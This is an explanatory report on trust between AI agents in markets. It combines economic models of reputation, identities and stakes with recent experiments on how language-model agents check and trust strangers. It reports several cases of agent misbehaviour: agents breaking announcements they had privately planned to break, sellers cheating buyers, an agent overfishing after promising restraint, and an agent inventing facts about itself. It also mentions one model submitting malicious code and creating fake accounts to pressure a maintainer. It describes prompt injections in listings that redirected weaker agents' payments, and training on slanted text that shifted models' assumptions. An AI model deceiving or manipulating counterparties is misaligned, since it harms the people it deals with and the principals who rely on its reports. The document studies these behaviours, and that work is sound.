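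Human foresight is probably the biggest difference. *Co-evolution of Preferences and Information in Simple Games of Trust* (Güth, Kliemt and Peleg, 2000) places real human decisions somewhere between the extremes that economists usually model, since both past experience and expectations of the future influence them. Developers likewise copy what has worked, but they can also work out what would be profitable and build it before anyone else has tried it.

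In *Learning to trust, learning to be trustworthy* (Berger, 2016), players switch to whatever behaviour earns the most against the current population, and a truster can pay to check a trustee's last action. The long-run outcome is the same even if most players start out distrustful, because the option to check gives trustees a reason to build a good record.

In the standing example, when at least one seller in five is honest, distrustful buyers start to check. Honest sellers then win all the orders, and distrust breaks down. If players keep switching gradually, the market approaches the balance of the inspection game, in which half the buyers check and only one seller in 15 cheats. That is much more honesty than the 75 per cent that results when *q* stays at 0.2. The calculations with a fixed *q* therefore apply mainly to work that buyers cannot check at an acceptable price.

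Developers can also raise *q* directly by having their agents share results with each other. If one developer's agents make up 40 per cent of all buyers and none of them knows sellers' records, sharing would raise the share of informed buyers from 20 to 60 per cent once the agents have dealt with enough of the sellers. That is above the level at which honesty is always more profitable for sellers, so even buyers from other developers could safely trust unfamiliar sellers. This requires no generosity from any buyer, since the developer's own agents gain by avoiding cheats.

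Developers of dishonest agents can also plan ahead, by building a seller that learns which buyers report their results, delivers to those buyers, and cheats the rest. This seller keeps a clean record and earns 10*q* + 20(1 − *q*)*x*. If any buyers trust blindly, that is more than an honest seller earns, however many informed buyers there are. To prevent this, buyers would have to make it hard for sellers to tell who reports, for example by sending some orders through accounts that look like those of careless customers.

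## How do today's AI agents behave towards strangers?

The buyers in these models respond to the honest share and to what they could gain or lose. Unless its developer adds a rule for dealing with strangers, an agent built on a language model relies on habits from training, which could make it respond to other things, such as a seller's price, tone or speed of reply. Researchers have tested such agents since 2025, mostly in games and simulated markets. Newer versions have already replaced many of the language models they used, so the kinds of mistake matter more than the exact numbers.

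### What models assume about a stranger

In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) estimated 20 models' starting assumptions in the trust game, meaning the fraction of the money each model expects a second player to return. They showed a model what five second players had returned and asked it to predict the next return. They then generated five new results from its answer, showed it those, and asked again. After about 20 rounds, the first examples no longer affected the answers, which settled around the model's starting assumption.

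Human second players return about 37 per cent of what they receive on average. GPT-4.1's predictions came closest to the human pattern, while GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast predicted lower returns. The first player breaks even when a third is returned, so a model that predicts slightly less than the human average would have reason to send nothing. Predictions from two older open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B, clustered around two separate values, so the same model could start out either trusting or distrustful.

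These predictions may be partly memorised from published experiments, since the prompt asked the model to imagine itself as a behavioural economist. The estimate for GPT-4.1 predicted that model's own choices as a second player only slightly better than the human data did.

The researchers also gave GPT-4.1 descriptions of the sender. It predicted a return of about 18 per cent to a sender who was neither kind nor competent, 20 per cent to one who was competent but not kind, 35 per cent to one who was kind but not competent, and 45 per cent to one who was both. If agents behave this way in markets, a counterparty could get better treatment simply by describing itself as kind.

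Training text can greatly shift a model's assumptions. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) further trained copies of the open model Qwen3-32B on invented articles about why people use chatbots. One copy's articles described users who mostly wanted to help others, and another's described users who mostly wanted to exploit them. Each copy then saw ten of its partner's past exchanges and moved first in a trust game with $10. In some versions, a random device decided how much came back, but another participant still kept the rest.

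| Partner and past exchanges | Sent by the copy trained on helpful users | Sent by the copy trained on exploitative users |
|---|---|---|
| Person, fair | $8.60 | $7.30 |
| Chatbot user, fair | $8.60 | $3.70 |
| Random device, fair | $8.90 | $9.00 |
| Person, exploitative | $4.30 | $0.08 |
| Random device, exploitative | $5.40 | $7.19 |

The second copy sent a chatbot user half of what it sent another person with the same record, although it did not predict a lower return from the chatbot user. Both copies predicted that a chatbot user with a fair record would return about $15 if sent all $10. If returns are proportional to the amount sent, the second copy lost a gain of about $1.80 because of the label.

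Both copies also made expensive mistakes by trusting too much. The second copy sent more than $7 to a device that had returned little. The first sent nothing to a person after seeing three exchanges in which that person cheated, but sent $4.30 after seeing ten.

A second open model, OLMo 3.1 32B, gave partly similar results. Its two versions sent an unfamiliar person $3.40 and $1.10, compared with $2.30 before the extra training, but the amounts they expected back did not differ in the same way. The difference between the Qwen copies was smaller when the stranger was an AI agent, so labels of this kind may matter less between agents. Beliefs about users shifted even when the hostile articles made up 1 per cent of the additional training text, which matters because nobody would deploy a model trained only on such articles. News reports about dishonest agents could therefore make later models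 more suspicious of agents in general.

### How much they check, and when they stop

Unlike the sender in the trust game, agents in the game from *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) can check an answer before relying on it. Four agents escape from a room if one of them submits the correct four-part password. Each agent knows one part, and for the other parts it sees only which teammates vouch for an answer. It can pay one of its four coins to work out a part for itself. An agent that submits a wrong password dies, but if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random, so waiting is dangerous too. Survivors keep their remaining coins if the team escapes.

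Three of the four agents ran the model under test. A script controlled the other, so Chen could decide when it would be wrong. As a baseline, Chen ran the models without memory of earlier games, so every teammate was a stranger. The number of checks per game ranged from 1.9 (GPT-5.4-mini) to 6.2 (Gemini 2.5 Flash). The stakes were the same for all six models, so this threefold difference suggests that at least some checked far more or far less than was best.

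With memory and a teammate that was always right, four models learned to check much less:

- GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks per game to 0.4.
- Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 2.6 to 0.6.
- Claude Opus 4.6 went from 4.9 to 1.3.
- Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 5.3 to 2.2.

These are cuts of roughly 60 to 85 per cent. GPT-5.4-mini made a smaller cut, from 1.9 to 1.2, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed, from 6.2 to 5.7.

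The models also reacted differently when the scripted teammate was wrong in the first game and right in the next ten. GPT-5.1 aimed 48 per cent of its checks at that teammate, up from 7 per cent in the baseline, and Gemini 3.1 Pro made a similar shift. The two Claude models spread their checks over the whole team, including teammates that had done nothing wrong. Sonnet made no more checks in total than with a flawless teammate.

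Failures close together left more lasting suspicion than the same number spread out. After errors in the first two games, Sonnet aimed 57 per cent of its checks at the teammate responsible, compared with 24 per cent when the errors came in the first and fifth games. For Opus, the figures were 53 and 37 per cent. The total number of checks barely differed, so the timing mainly changed which teammate the models suspected. Reacting to a cluster can be sensible, since several errors in a row may mean that an update has broken something. But a dishonest agent could exploit this by spacing out its failures.

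GPT-5.1 earned the most coins on every schedule and Gemini 2.5 Flash the least. In the games with failures, Flash's agents survived 44 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for GPT-5.1. Random eliminations after nobody submitted a password accounted for 99 per cent of the Flash agents' deaths. Chen concludes that making agents check as much as possible is not a safety policy, because a team that keeps checking may never act.

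The warning is fair, but the experiment does not show that distrust caused the indecision. Flash may be slow to commit regardless of how much it trusts its teammates. The game also favours trust, because the scripted teammate was right in at least eight games out of eleven, gained nothing from being wrong, and shared the team's goal of escaping. Each model played only five runs with the reliable teammate and ten on each failure schedule.

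### When the seller knows more than the buyer

A seller may gain by misleading the buyer. In car repair, for example, the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car, and the customer may never find out whether the repair was necessary. Economists call such services credence goods. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulated markets for these goods with GPT-5.1 as both buyer and seller.

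Each market had four sellers and four buyers. A buyer had either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and did not know which. Sellers could provide a cheap treatment, which cost them 2 and fixed only small problems, or an expensive one, which cost them 6 and fixed both. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer. Buyers could also stay out of the market and earn 1.6. Sellers posted a price for each treatment before learning what each buyer needed. They could then cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (under-treatment) or by charging for the expensive treatment after giving the cheap one.

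When the market ran for a single round without further rules, it broke down. Sellers with no stated goal asked for 5 and 8 on average, and planned to give the cheap treatment at the high price every time. No buyer came, which was the right choice because they would have lost an average of 3. But buyers also stayed away when the researchers told sellers to care only about fairness, although those sellers were mostly honest and a visit would have been worth about 4. Buyers came only when the researchers told sellers to maximise the two sides' joint payoff, and those sellers charged about 2 and 6 and lost money.

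When a liability rule forced sellers to fix every problem, all the buyers entered the market. But sellers with no stated goal then charged 8 for either treatment, which left buyers with 2, barely more than they would have earned by staying out.

Another rule, which economists call verifiability, made sellers charge for the treatment they had actually given. In theory, this rule lets a seller use its prices to prove that it has no reason to lie. A seller that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one makes a profit of 1 either way, so buyers can believe its diagnosis. GPT-5.1 agents mostly failed to use this. Self-interested sellers set prices with equal profits, but buyers refused them. Buyers accepted lower prices from sellers with no stated goal, and those sellers then under-treated them.

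The buyers' one-round choices were more reasonable than Erlei and Meub suggest when they conclude that the buyers looked at prices and ignored the sellers' incentives. At the average prices, every offer the buyers accepted was worth taking if about 37 per cent of sellers were honest, and every offer they refused was worth taking only if at least 53 per cent were. GPT-5.1 therefore behaved like a buyer that follows the threshold rule and assumes that a little under half of sellers are honest. But it seemed to use the same estimate in every market, although nearly all the sellers were honest in some and none were in others.

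Repetition did not correct that estimate, though it should have. In 16-round markets, prices fell and most buyers entered, but sellers kept cheating. The table compares how often sellers under-treated big problems with results from an experiment that Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published in 2011, in which people played nearly the same game.

| Rule in the 16-round market | People | GPT-5.1, no stated goal | GPT-5.1, instructed to care only about fairness |
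|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | over 99% | 2% |
| Buyers can recognise sellers | 64% | 87% | 5% |
| Sellers must charge for the treatment given | 53% | 100% | under 1% |
| Both | 36% | 99% | 2% |

The two rules together halved under-treatment among people but made almost no difference among GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated goal. One sentence about fairness nearly eliminated under-treatment by GPT-5.1 sellers. The share of honest agents in a market may depend much more on their principals' instructions than on the market's rules, at least when, as here, a seller's reputation is only what each buyer remembers of it.

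Buyers gave sellers little reason to behave better. Self-interested sellers that buyers could recognise under-treated nearly every big problem, at an average price of 4.1. Buying was then worth about 0.9, compared with 1.6 for staying out of the market, but buyers still bought 78 per cent of the time. The hot stove effect predicts instead that a few bad deals will drive a buyer away permanently.

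The paper also reports that making sellers recognisable raised the market's total income when the sellers had no stated goal and lowered it when they were self-interested. This reversal may be partly due to chance. If sellers under-treat every big problem, a market can achieve at most 32 per cent of the possible gains on average, but one such market reportedly achieved 47 per cent, most likely because more than the intended half of its buyers' problems happened to be small. The cheating rates are more reliable, but they come from one model, and everyone knew when the last round would be, which makes a good reputation less valuable.

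GPT-5.1 was also the most successful model in Chen's game, where it quickly focused its checks on a teammate that had failed, but in this market it kept paying sellers that had failed it. A model's good judgement in one task is therefore weak evidence that it will judge well in another.

### What a stranger's promise is worth

A stranger can also announce what it will do. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models keep to such announcements. Groups of five agents played six classic games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced a choice to the others, and then made its actual choice in private. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick.

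No model was consistently honest or dishonest. Among agents of the same kind, GPT-5.2 broke 15 to 97 per cent of its announcements, Claude 0 to 62 per cent and Llama 10 to 99 per cent, depending on the game. In the games with the most broken announcements, agents had already planned more than 90 per cent of the breaches privately.

An agent can break its announcement without hurting anyone. In one game, five diners split a bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Llama agents usually announced an expensive meal but ordered a cheap one. They earned almost 3 points each, which is the score when everyone orders the cheap meal. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements about as often, but they ordered expensive meals and earned 2 points each.

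Announcements were often least reliable in the first round, which matters most for an agent meeting strangers. In the diners' game, Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round and only 6 per cent in the second. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, both Claude and GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly all of their first announcements and hardly any by the end. But GPT-5.2 agents in the diners' game and Llama agents in two other games broke most of their announcements in every round, and GPT-5.2 agents became less reliable over time in a game where one player has to volunteer to take a loss for everyone.

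Agents that believed announcements could lose heavily in mixed groups. One Llama agent dining with four GPT-5.2 agents earned 0.82 per round, while they earned 2.37 each. With four Claude agents, it earned 0.02 and they earned 2.62 each. It tended to order a cheap meal when the others said they would, but they then ordered expensive ones. It never recovered over ten rounds. It did even worse when it spoke last, because it had heard more false announcements and relied on them. The gaps were much smaller in the other games, where believing an announcement did not hand money directly to whoever made it.

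An agent can also be honest and still be bad to deal with. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played a dining game together, both soon began admitting that they would order expensive meals. Their ratings of each other's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but each still earned only 2 points. A buyer agent that rates sellers by whether their words match their actions could likewise give a good score to a seller that openly offers a bad deal.

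Each agent in these games was instructed to maximise its own outcome, and none had to do what it announced. The results therefore show that a stranger's stated plan is weak evidence of what it will do when there is no penalty for lying, but they do not measure how often the same models would break a contract.

Kumar, Eilender and Anderson found a more damaging pattern in a simulated fishery, where five agents share a lake whose fish can recover if the agents don't take too many. Groups of five ordinary Qwen agents sustained the fishery for all 12 months. When the copy trained on exploitative users replaced one of them, none of the 15 groups lasted that long, and the average was 3.7 months. In the months after the newcomer had promised to limit its catch, it exceeded that limit 82 per cent of the time. The ordinary agents could not exclude it, whereas a buyer in an open market can leave.

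Agents have also behaved deceptively outside games. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published an account of a test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

### How agents choose among unfamiliar sellers

An agent looking for a new supplier usually has several strangers to choose from. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) studied that choice in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

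Two of the better models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the best possible result when they were given the three businesses that best matched a request. They did worse with an ordinary search engine. When the list of results grew from three businesses to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they had found.

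One reason may be that the agents rarely waited. Every model chose the first offer it received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time, and seldom accepted the third. Answering first gave an estimated 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even in the mildest case, when GPT-4.1 was hiring a contractor, it chose the first offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13 per cent.

Taking the first acceptable offer saves time and loses little if all the offers are alike. But Rauwolf and Bryson's simulations suggested that sellers treat buyers better when buyers can compare several sellers, and a buyer that never looks at a second quote loses that benefit. A fast reply is also a poor sign of honesty, because a seller with no intention of doing a job can answer sooner than one that first has to work out whether it can do it.

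The researchers then let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. The text claimed fake awards or thousands of satisfied customers, warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or contained a prompt injection, which is text written to look like a command that the reading agent must obey. The models differed widely:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of these tactics.
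- GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, though a strongly worded injection worked on Gemini in the restaurant market.
- GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were vulnerable to several tactics, and injections often redirected all of their payments to the manipulator.

A manipulator can send the same text to every agent and profit from those that run on the weakest models. A buyer that runs on a cheap model may therefore encounter a smaller share of honest sellers than other buyers in the same market. The tests show which offers attract an agent, but not whether it would detect a seller that cheats, because no seller took payment without delivering and no agent could learn from earlier purchases.

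Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents trading real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each received a budget of $100. Their agents posted listings and haggled in a chat channel without asking anyone for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The employees then met to exchange the goods.

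Anthropic also ran three comparison versions of the market. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus agents completed about two more deals per person. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

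The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice. They rated their deals as no less fair, and of the 28 people who were represented once by each model, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. So although complaints from principals are likely to make agents more cautious about cheats, they will do little to correct an agent that regularly pays too much.

*Project Deal* reveals less about trust between strangers, because the traders were colleagues who had to hand over their goods in person, and all the agents ran on one developer's models. A seller who lied about an item would have seen the buyer again at work. This gave the traders what Yamagishi calls assurance, so their agents had little need to check each other's claims. Still, agents can give false accounts of themselves even when nobody is trying to cheat. While two agents were arranging a day out with a dog, one made up details about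 its own life, including a recent move to a new home.

### Too much trust, too little, or the wrong cues?

These experiments do not show that agents generally trust too much or too little. GPT-5.1 turned away honest sellers in the one-round markets, kept paying dishonest ones in the longer markets, and adjusted well to a reliable teammate in Chen's game. Making it more trusting everywhere would reduce the first error but worsen the second. None of the experiments combined strangers, real money and deliberate cheats, so nobody knows how large either error is in actual trade.

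There is better evidence that agents rely on the wrong cues. Depending on the model, a low price, a quick reply, an announcement, an invented award or a label changed what agents did. A cheat can easily supply most of these cues. In Erlei and Meub's market, providing too little treatment for a big problem saved the seller 4, so a cheat could charge less than an honest seller and still earn more.

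Relying on such cues can be worse than choosing at random. Suppose that 80 per cent of the sellers in the standing example are honest. A buyer that picks one at random gains 2 on average. If each cheat is twice as likely as each honest seller to answer first, only two-thirds of first offers come from honest sellers, and a buyer that always takes the first offer loses 3.3 on average. Even an accurate estimate of the share of honest sellers in the market would overstate how often this buyer picks one.

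Developers can test for this fairly easily before an agent handles money by showing it the same seller, with the same record and terms, and changing only the order of the offers, the tone of the description or the label. If the agent spends a different amount, it is responding to something a dishonest seller could fake.

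## When does the fear of losing a reputation keep an agent honest?

A long record of good deliveries is harder to fake than a friendly tone or a quick reply. It may also keep the seller honest, because cheating puts future sales at risk. A developer that plans ahead can compare what its agent could steal today with what the agent could earn by staying honest, which the sellers in the basic models of copying cannot do.

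### One theft against all later earnings

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when sellers keep their promises if no court enforces them. They assumed that sellers care only about money and that a cheated buyer tells all the others at once, so a seller that cheats loses all its later sales. Even then, a seller delivers what it promised only if its future profits are worth more than the gain from cheating once.

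Let β, the discount factor, be the value today of earning 1 at the next deal. It is below 1 partly because people prefer to have money sooner, but for a software agent mainly because there may be no next deal. An honest seller that earns *h* per deal can expect *h* + β*h* + β²*h* and so on, which adds up to *h*/(1 − β). A cheat earns *k* once and then nothing. Honesty therefore pays when

*h*/(1 − β) ≥ *k*, or equivalently β ≥ 1 − *h*/*k*

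In the running example, *h* is 10 and *k* is 20, so β must be at least 0.5. If β is 0.9, staying honest is worth 100 and cheating is worth only 20.

The condition fails if competition pushes the price down to the cost of good work, because *h* is then zero. Buyers therefore have to pay a premium, which Klein and Leffler compare to "protection money". In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), Shapiro worked out how large the premium must be. An earlier version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), sets the lowest safe price at the cost of good work plus interest on what the seller would save by doing the worst work it could get away with.

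Suppose good work costs the seller 10, worthless work costs nothing, and the interest rate is 10 per cent per deal. The lowest safe price is then 11. At that price, an honest seller makes 1 on each order, and its present and future profits are worth 11 today, the same amount it would get by cheating once. At a price of 10.50, the honest profits are worth only 5.50, while cheating brings in 10.50. A buyer agent that haggles every seller down to its lowest price can therefore remove the seller's reason to do good work. To know when to stop haggling, the buyer agent needs a rough idea of what the work costs.

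The premium doesn't necessarily make sellers rich. In Shapiro's model, newcomers have to sell at the price of worthless work until they have proved themselves, so this seller loses 10 on its first order and slowly earns it back. Klein and Leffler add that firms compete away the extra profit by spending it on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a sign, advertising or a carpet cut to fit one shop. This spending works as collateral, but a seller agent has little of it to lose, since its operator usually rents the model and computing power and can use both again under another name.

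Another condition suits human firms better than software. A higher price keeps a seller honest only if the seller cannot sell too much more by cheating. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, Klein and Leffler put the limit at about 20 times the seller's honest output. They thought firms would rarely exceed it because production costs rise with output. Sending the same junk file to a thousand buyers costs almost nothing, so a popular seller agent could pass this limit before anyone complained.

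Slow detection has a similar effect. If buyers notice cheating only after *n* deals, the condition for honesty becomes βⁿ ≥ 1 − *h*/*k*. In the standing example with β at 0.9, they have to notice within six deals. Faster trading helps only if buyers also detect cheating faster, because it brings the next deal closer, which raises β, but also lets a cheat complete more deals before the first complaint.

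A known end date can destroy a seller's incentive to be honest. In the last period the seller has no later sales to lose, so it cheats. Buyers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality in that period, so the seller has nothing to lose by cheating in the period before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first period. Klein and Leffler note that this happens only if buyers know a date beyond which the firm will not trade. A developer that announces when it will retire a seller agent creates such a date, unless the replacement also trades under the developer's name. Erlei and Meub's markets, where GPT-5.1 sellers kept cheating, also had a known end date.

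Klein and Leffler also assume, in a footnote, that a cheat cannot come back under a new name.

### When a new name costs nothing

If buyers treated newcomers as well as established sellers, a cheat in the running example could take 20 from every buyer and change its name each time. An honest seller would earn only 10 per deal, so cheating would be more profitable whatever the value of β. To deter cheating, starting again has to cost a seller at least (*k* − *h*)/β, which is about 11 when β is 0.9. This is more than the extra 10 the cheat gains because the cost comes one deal later. Buyers cannot tell a returning cheat from a genuine newcomer, so genuine newcomers have to pay this cost too.

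A genuine newcomer will accept this cost if its later earnings are worth more. With these payoffs, this holds exactly when β is at least 1 − *h*/*k*, the same condition as before. Free names therefore need not prevent honesty where it would otherwise be profitable, but they make newcomers bear its cost.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, proved a more general result. In their model, a computer system repeatedly pairs players at random. If both cooperate, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains. After each round, new players replace a share α of the existing ones. Everyone can see the full history of every name, but anyone can take a new name for free.

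When players must keep the same name, they can punish a cheat in the next round, and almost everyone cooperates. A cheat who can take a new name for free avoids the punishment by returning as a newcomer. Players could instead threaten to stop cooperating with everybody as soon as anyone cheats, but in a large population somebody soon cheats by mistake or for fun, and all cooperation ends.

A sturdier convention is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who cooperate anyway because they will be better off once they have a record. The average gain per player is then lower than with fixed names by a fraction

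α/(2 − α)

The loss is about 5 per cent if a tenth of the players leave each round, and 11 per cent if a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick proved that when the population is large and mistakes happen, no other stable arrangement does much better. Veterans have to do sufficiently better than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again as newcomers. Transferring value from newcomers to veterans creates this gap with the least waste. Starting newcomers on small deals wastes more, because nobody receives what they give up, but it also limits a buyer's losses.

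Real dues are usually milder. New sellers may have to accept lower prices, for example, as in the eBay experiment by Resnick and colleagues.

In a market where new names are free, distrust of newcomers helps keep established sellers honest. If every agent fully trusted newcomers by default, a cheat could drop its name and lose nothing. This weakens the case for trusting strangers more, even though buyers harm honest newcomers by refusing them. Buyers can still refuse newcomers too often, since newcomers only need to be treated badly enough to deter a cheat from starting again under a new name.

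#### Fees and lasting identifiers

If each new name costs money, established players can treat newcomers well instead of badly. Unlike a deliberately slow registration process, an entry fee need not waste anything, because someone receives it. But the same fee has to work for rich and poor players. In Friedman and Resnick's example, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, so a fee that deters the rich from cheating keeps the poor out. In an agent market, a fee high enough to deter a firm with ten thousand seller agents would probably exclude a student who runs one translation agent.

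"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" favors once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. An intermediary gives each person one identifier for each field of activity, such as a particular auction site, and never issues a replacement. People could still trade under ordinary, replaceable names, but others would treat those names with suspicion. Choosing the lasting identifier therefore commits a person to keeping their record. In the paper's model, this restores nearly full cooperation without excluding the poor.

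The intermediary does not need to know which identifier belongs to whom. Friedman and Resnick compare the method to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside. The intermediary checks who sent the envelope and that the sender has not had an identifier before. It then signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter, which the intermediary never reads. A cryptographic technique called a blind signature does the same.

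For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to a person or a firm, because an operator can create unlimited wallets and copies of an agent. Even with one identifier per person or firm, a fraudster can borrow or buy other people's identifiers, and a firm can set up subsidiaries. These methods still cost more than a new wallet, which may be enough to deter small frauds.

### Why a good record can make cheating more tempting

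The players in Friedman and Resnick's model always have the same amount at stake. In a real market, a seller with a good record attracts more and larger orders, so it also has more to steal. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, built a model around this problem, with markets for AI agents as their main application. It uses these quantities:

- *F* is the seller's score, from 0 to 1.
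- *M* is the maturity of its record, also from 0 to 1, meaning how much recent evidence supports the score.
- *v*(*F*, *M*) is the volume of business that buyers entrust to the seller in one period. (Earlier, *v* was the price of a check.)
- *f* is the share of that business an honest seller keeps as its fee.
- θ is the share a cheat can take.
- κR is the fixed cost of getting back into business after cheating.

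A seller's business grows with both its score and the maturity of its record, and each makes the other more valuable. In the simulations, business *v* is the square root of the product of score *F* and maturity *M*. A seller with a score of 0.9 gets 0.3 units of business if its maturity is 0.1, and 0.9 units if its maturity is 0.9.

In each period, the seller chooses to continue or cheat. If it continues, it earns its fee and decides how much effort to put into the work, which affects its future score. If it cheats, it takes θ*v*, pays κR, and either starts again under a new name or carries on with a damaged record.

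A better record gives the seller more future fees to lose, but it also increases what the seller can take at once. If records change very slowly and nobody posts a stake, the second effect is stronger when θ is greater than *f*/(1 − β). This condition applies Klein and Leffler's comparison to each unit of business. The table shows the results for θ = 0.8, *f* = 0.1 and κR = 0.2, assuming that a seller that starts again gets only 0.01 units of business and never rebuilds.

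| Seller's business *v* | Cheat, β = 0.8 | Stay honest, β = 0.8 | Cheat, β = 0.95 | Stay honest, β = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.12 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 2.00 |

When β is 0.95, the seller always does better by being honest, and the advantage grows with its business. When β is 0.8, the seller stays honest while its business is small and cheats once that business passes about 0.65. Its record is perfect until then, so a buyer that entrusts more to a seller the longer it behaves well would have entrusted the most just when the seller starts cheating.

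Buyers can reduce the danger by letting the seller hold less of their money at once, such as by paying in stages. If this halves θ to 0.4, the seller in the table never gains by cheating, even when β is 0.8. But *v* is the seller's total business with all buyers, so one careful buyer hardly changes the seller's incentives. A high score doesn't limit losses either. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a buyer that turns a registry's score directly into a payment decision can put any amount at risk.

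#### Cheating without changing names

A seller that cheats may lose so little reputation that it doesn't need a new name. Suppose a market treats a theft like any other bad review, and each new review makes up a tenth of the score. If a seller's score and maturity are both 0.9, a theft lowers its score to 0.81, while its record continues to mature. Under the formula from the simulations, the seller loses only about 5 per cent of its business.

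Gatta and colleagues prove that, for a given value of future business, cheating is at least as attractive to a seller that keeps more of its old record afterwards as to one that must start from almost nothing. In their simulations, cheating is generally the best choice for fewer combinations of score and maturity when a cheat has to start again. But a seller that can choose between keeping its old record and starting again under a new name will choose whichever hurts it less. A market therefore has to make thefts count for much more than ordinary complaints and make it hard to build up a new name.

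### What a stake adds and what it costs

Gatta and colleagues also consider a stake in proportion to the seller's business. Let κS be the stake per unit of business and *a* the cost of locking up one unit of money for one period, such as the interest it could have earned elsewhere. If the seller cheats, it gets (θ − κS)*v* − κR in that period. If it stays honest and spends nothing on effort, it gets (*f* − *a*κS)*v*. Cheating therefore brings in more at once by

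[θ − *f* − κS(1 − *a*)]*v* − κR

The factor 1 − *a* appears because an honest seller also bears a cost for holding the stake. The gain from cheating is greatest for a seller with a perfect score and a fully mature record, whose business is *v*(1,1). Setting the expression to zero for this seller gives the threshold

(θ − *f* − κR/*v*(1,1))/(1 − *a*)

If the stake is below a threshold, a seller at one or more levels of reputation gains more by cheating immediately than by staying honest. For θ = 0.8, *f* = 0.1, κR = 0.2, *v*(1,1) = 1 and *a* = 0.05, the threshold is 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. With a stake of 0.4, the best-established seller gets 0.20 by cheating and 0.08 by staying honest. A seller with half as much business gets nothing by cheating and 0.04 by staying honest.

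This threshold leaves out future fees, so it is usually higher than necessary. In the table's example with β at 0.8, later fees provide most of the incentive to be honest, and a stake of about 0.14 is enough to keep even the best-established seller honest. The simulations show the same pattern. In one set, with slowly changing records, β at 0.9 and slightly different payoffs, the immediate threshold would be about 0.61, but cheating was no longer the best choice for any seller by the time the stake reached 0.3.

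In the simulations, larger stakes and higher values of β generally narrowed the range of reputations at which cheating was best. But the simple results no longer held when scores and maturity changed faster. A better record could then increase or reduce the temptation to cheat, depending on where the seller started.

Honest sellers pay for stakes too. In the example, a stake of 0.53 uses up more than a quarter of an honest seller's fee, and a stake of 0.14 uses up 7 per cent. If *a* is greater than 1 − β, holding the stake for good costs an honest seller more than losing it once. A larger stake can then make cheating more tempting for a seller with a lot of business. Under the model's assumptions, and in the limit where records never change, this added temptation is never enough to make an honest seller cheat. Gatta and colleagues left the case where stakes are so expensive that they use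 up the whole fee for later work.

Stakes can also lower the quality of honest work. When no seller cheats, a larger stake either reduces effort or leaves it unchanged, because each unit of future business becomes less profitable, which makes a good score less valuable. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating, and they suggest paying interest on it, which would lower *a*. A higher score also weakens the incentive to make an effort, while a more mature record strengthens it.

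However, this model counts a seller as honest even if it takes its fee and makes no effort. In the limit where records never change, making no effort is the seller's best choice. The stake protects a buyer from a seller that runs off with the money, but not from a careless Finnish translation.

The model also assumes that every cheat loses its stake. If only half of them do, the stake needed in the example rises from 0.14 to about 0.41, because honest sellers still bear the full cost of holding it. Friedman and Resnick mention such deposits but note that, unlike an entry fee, they need a central authority to decide who has misbehaved. When people dispute the quality of the work, deciding who cheated may well be harder than collecting the money. Nobody has yet measured θ, β or *a* in a real agent market, so the figures here illustrate the mechanism, and a marketplace cannot use them to set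 its stake.

### What a record is worth after an update

An operator can replace an agent's model, prompt or tools overnight, or sell the agent to someone else, while its name and ratings stay the same. A buyer can then use the agent's record to predict the next delivery only if whatever produced the past deliveries will also produce that one. For the record to deter cheating, the party that decides whether to cheat must be the one who will suffer if the record is damaged.

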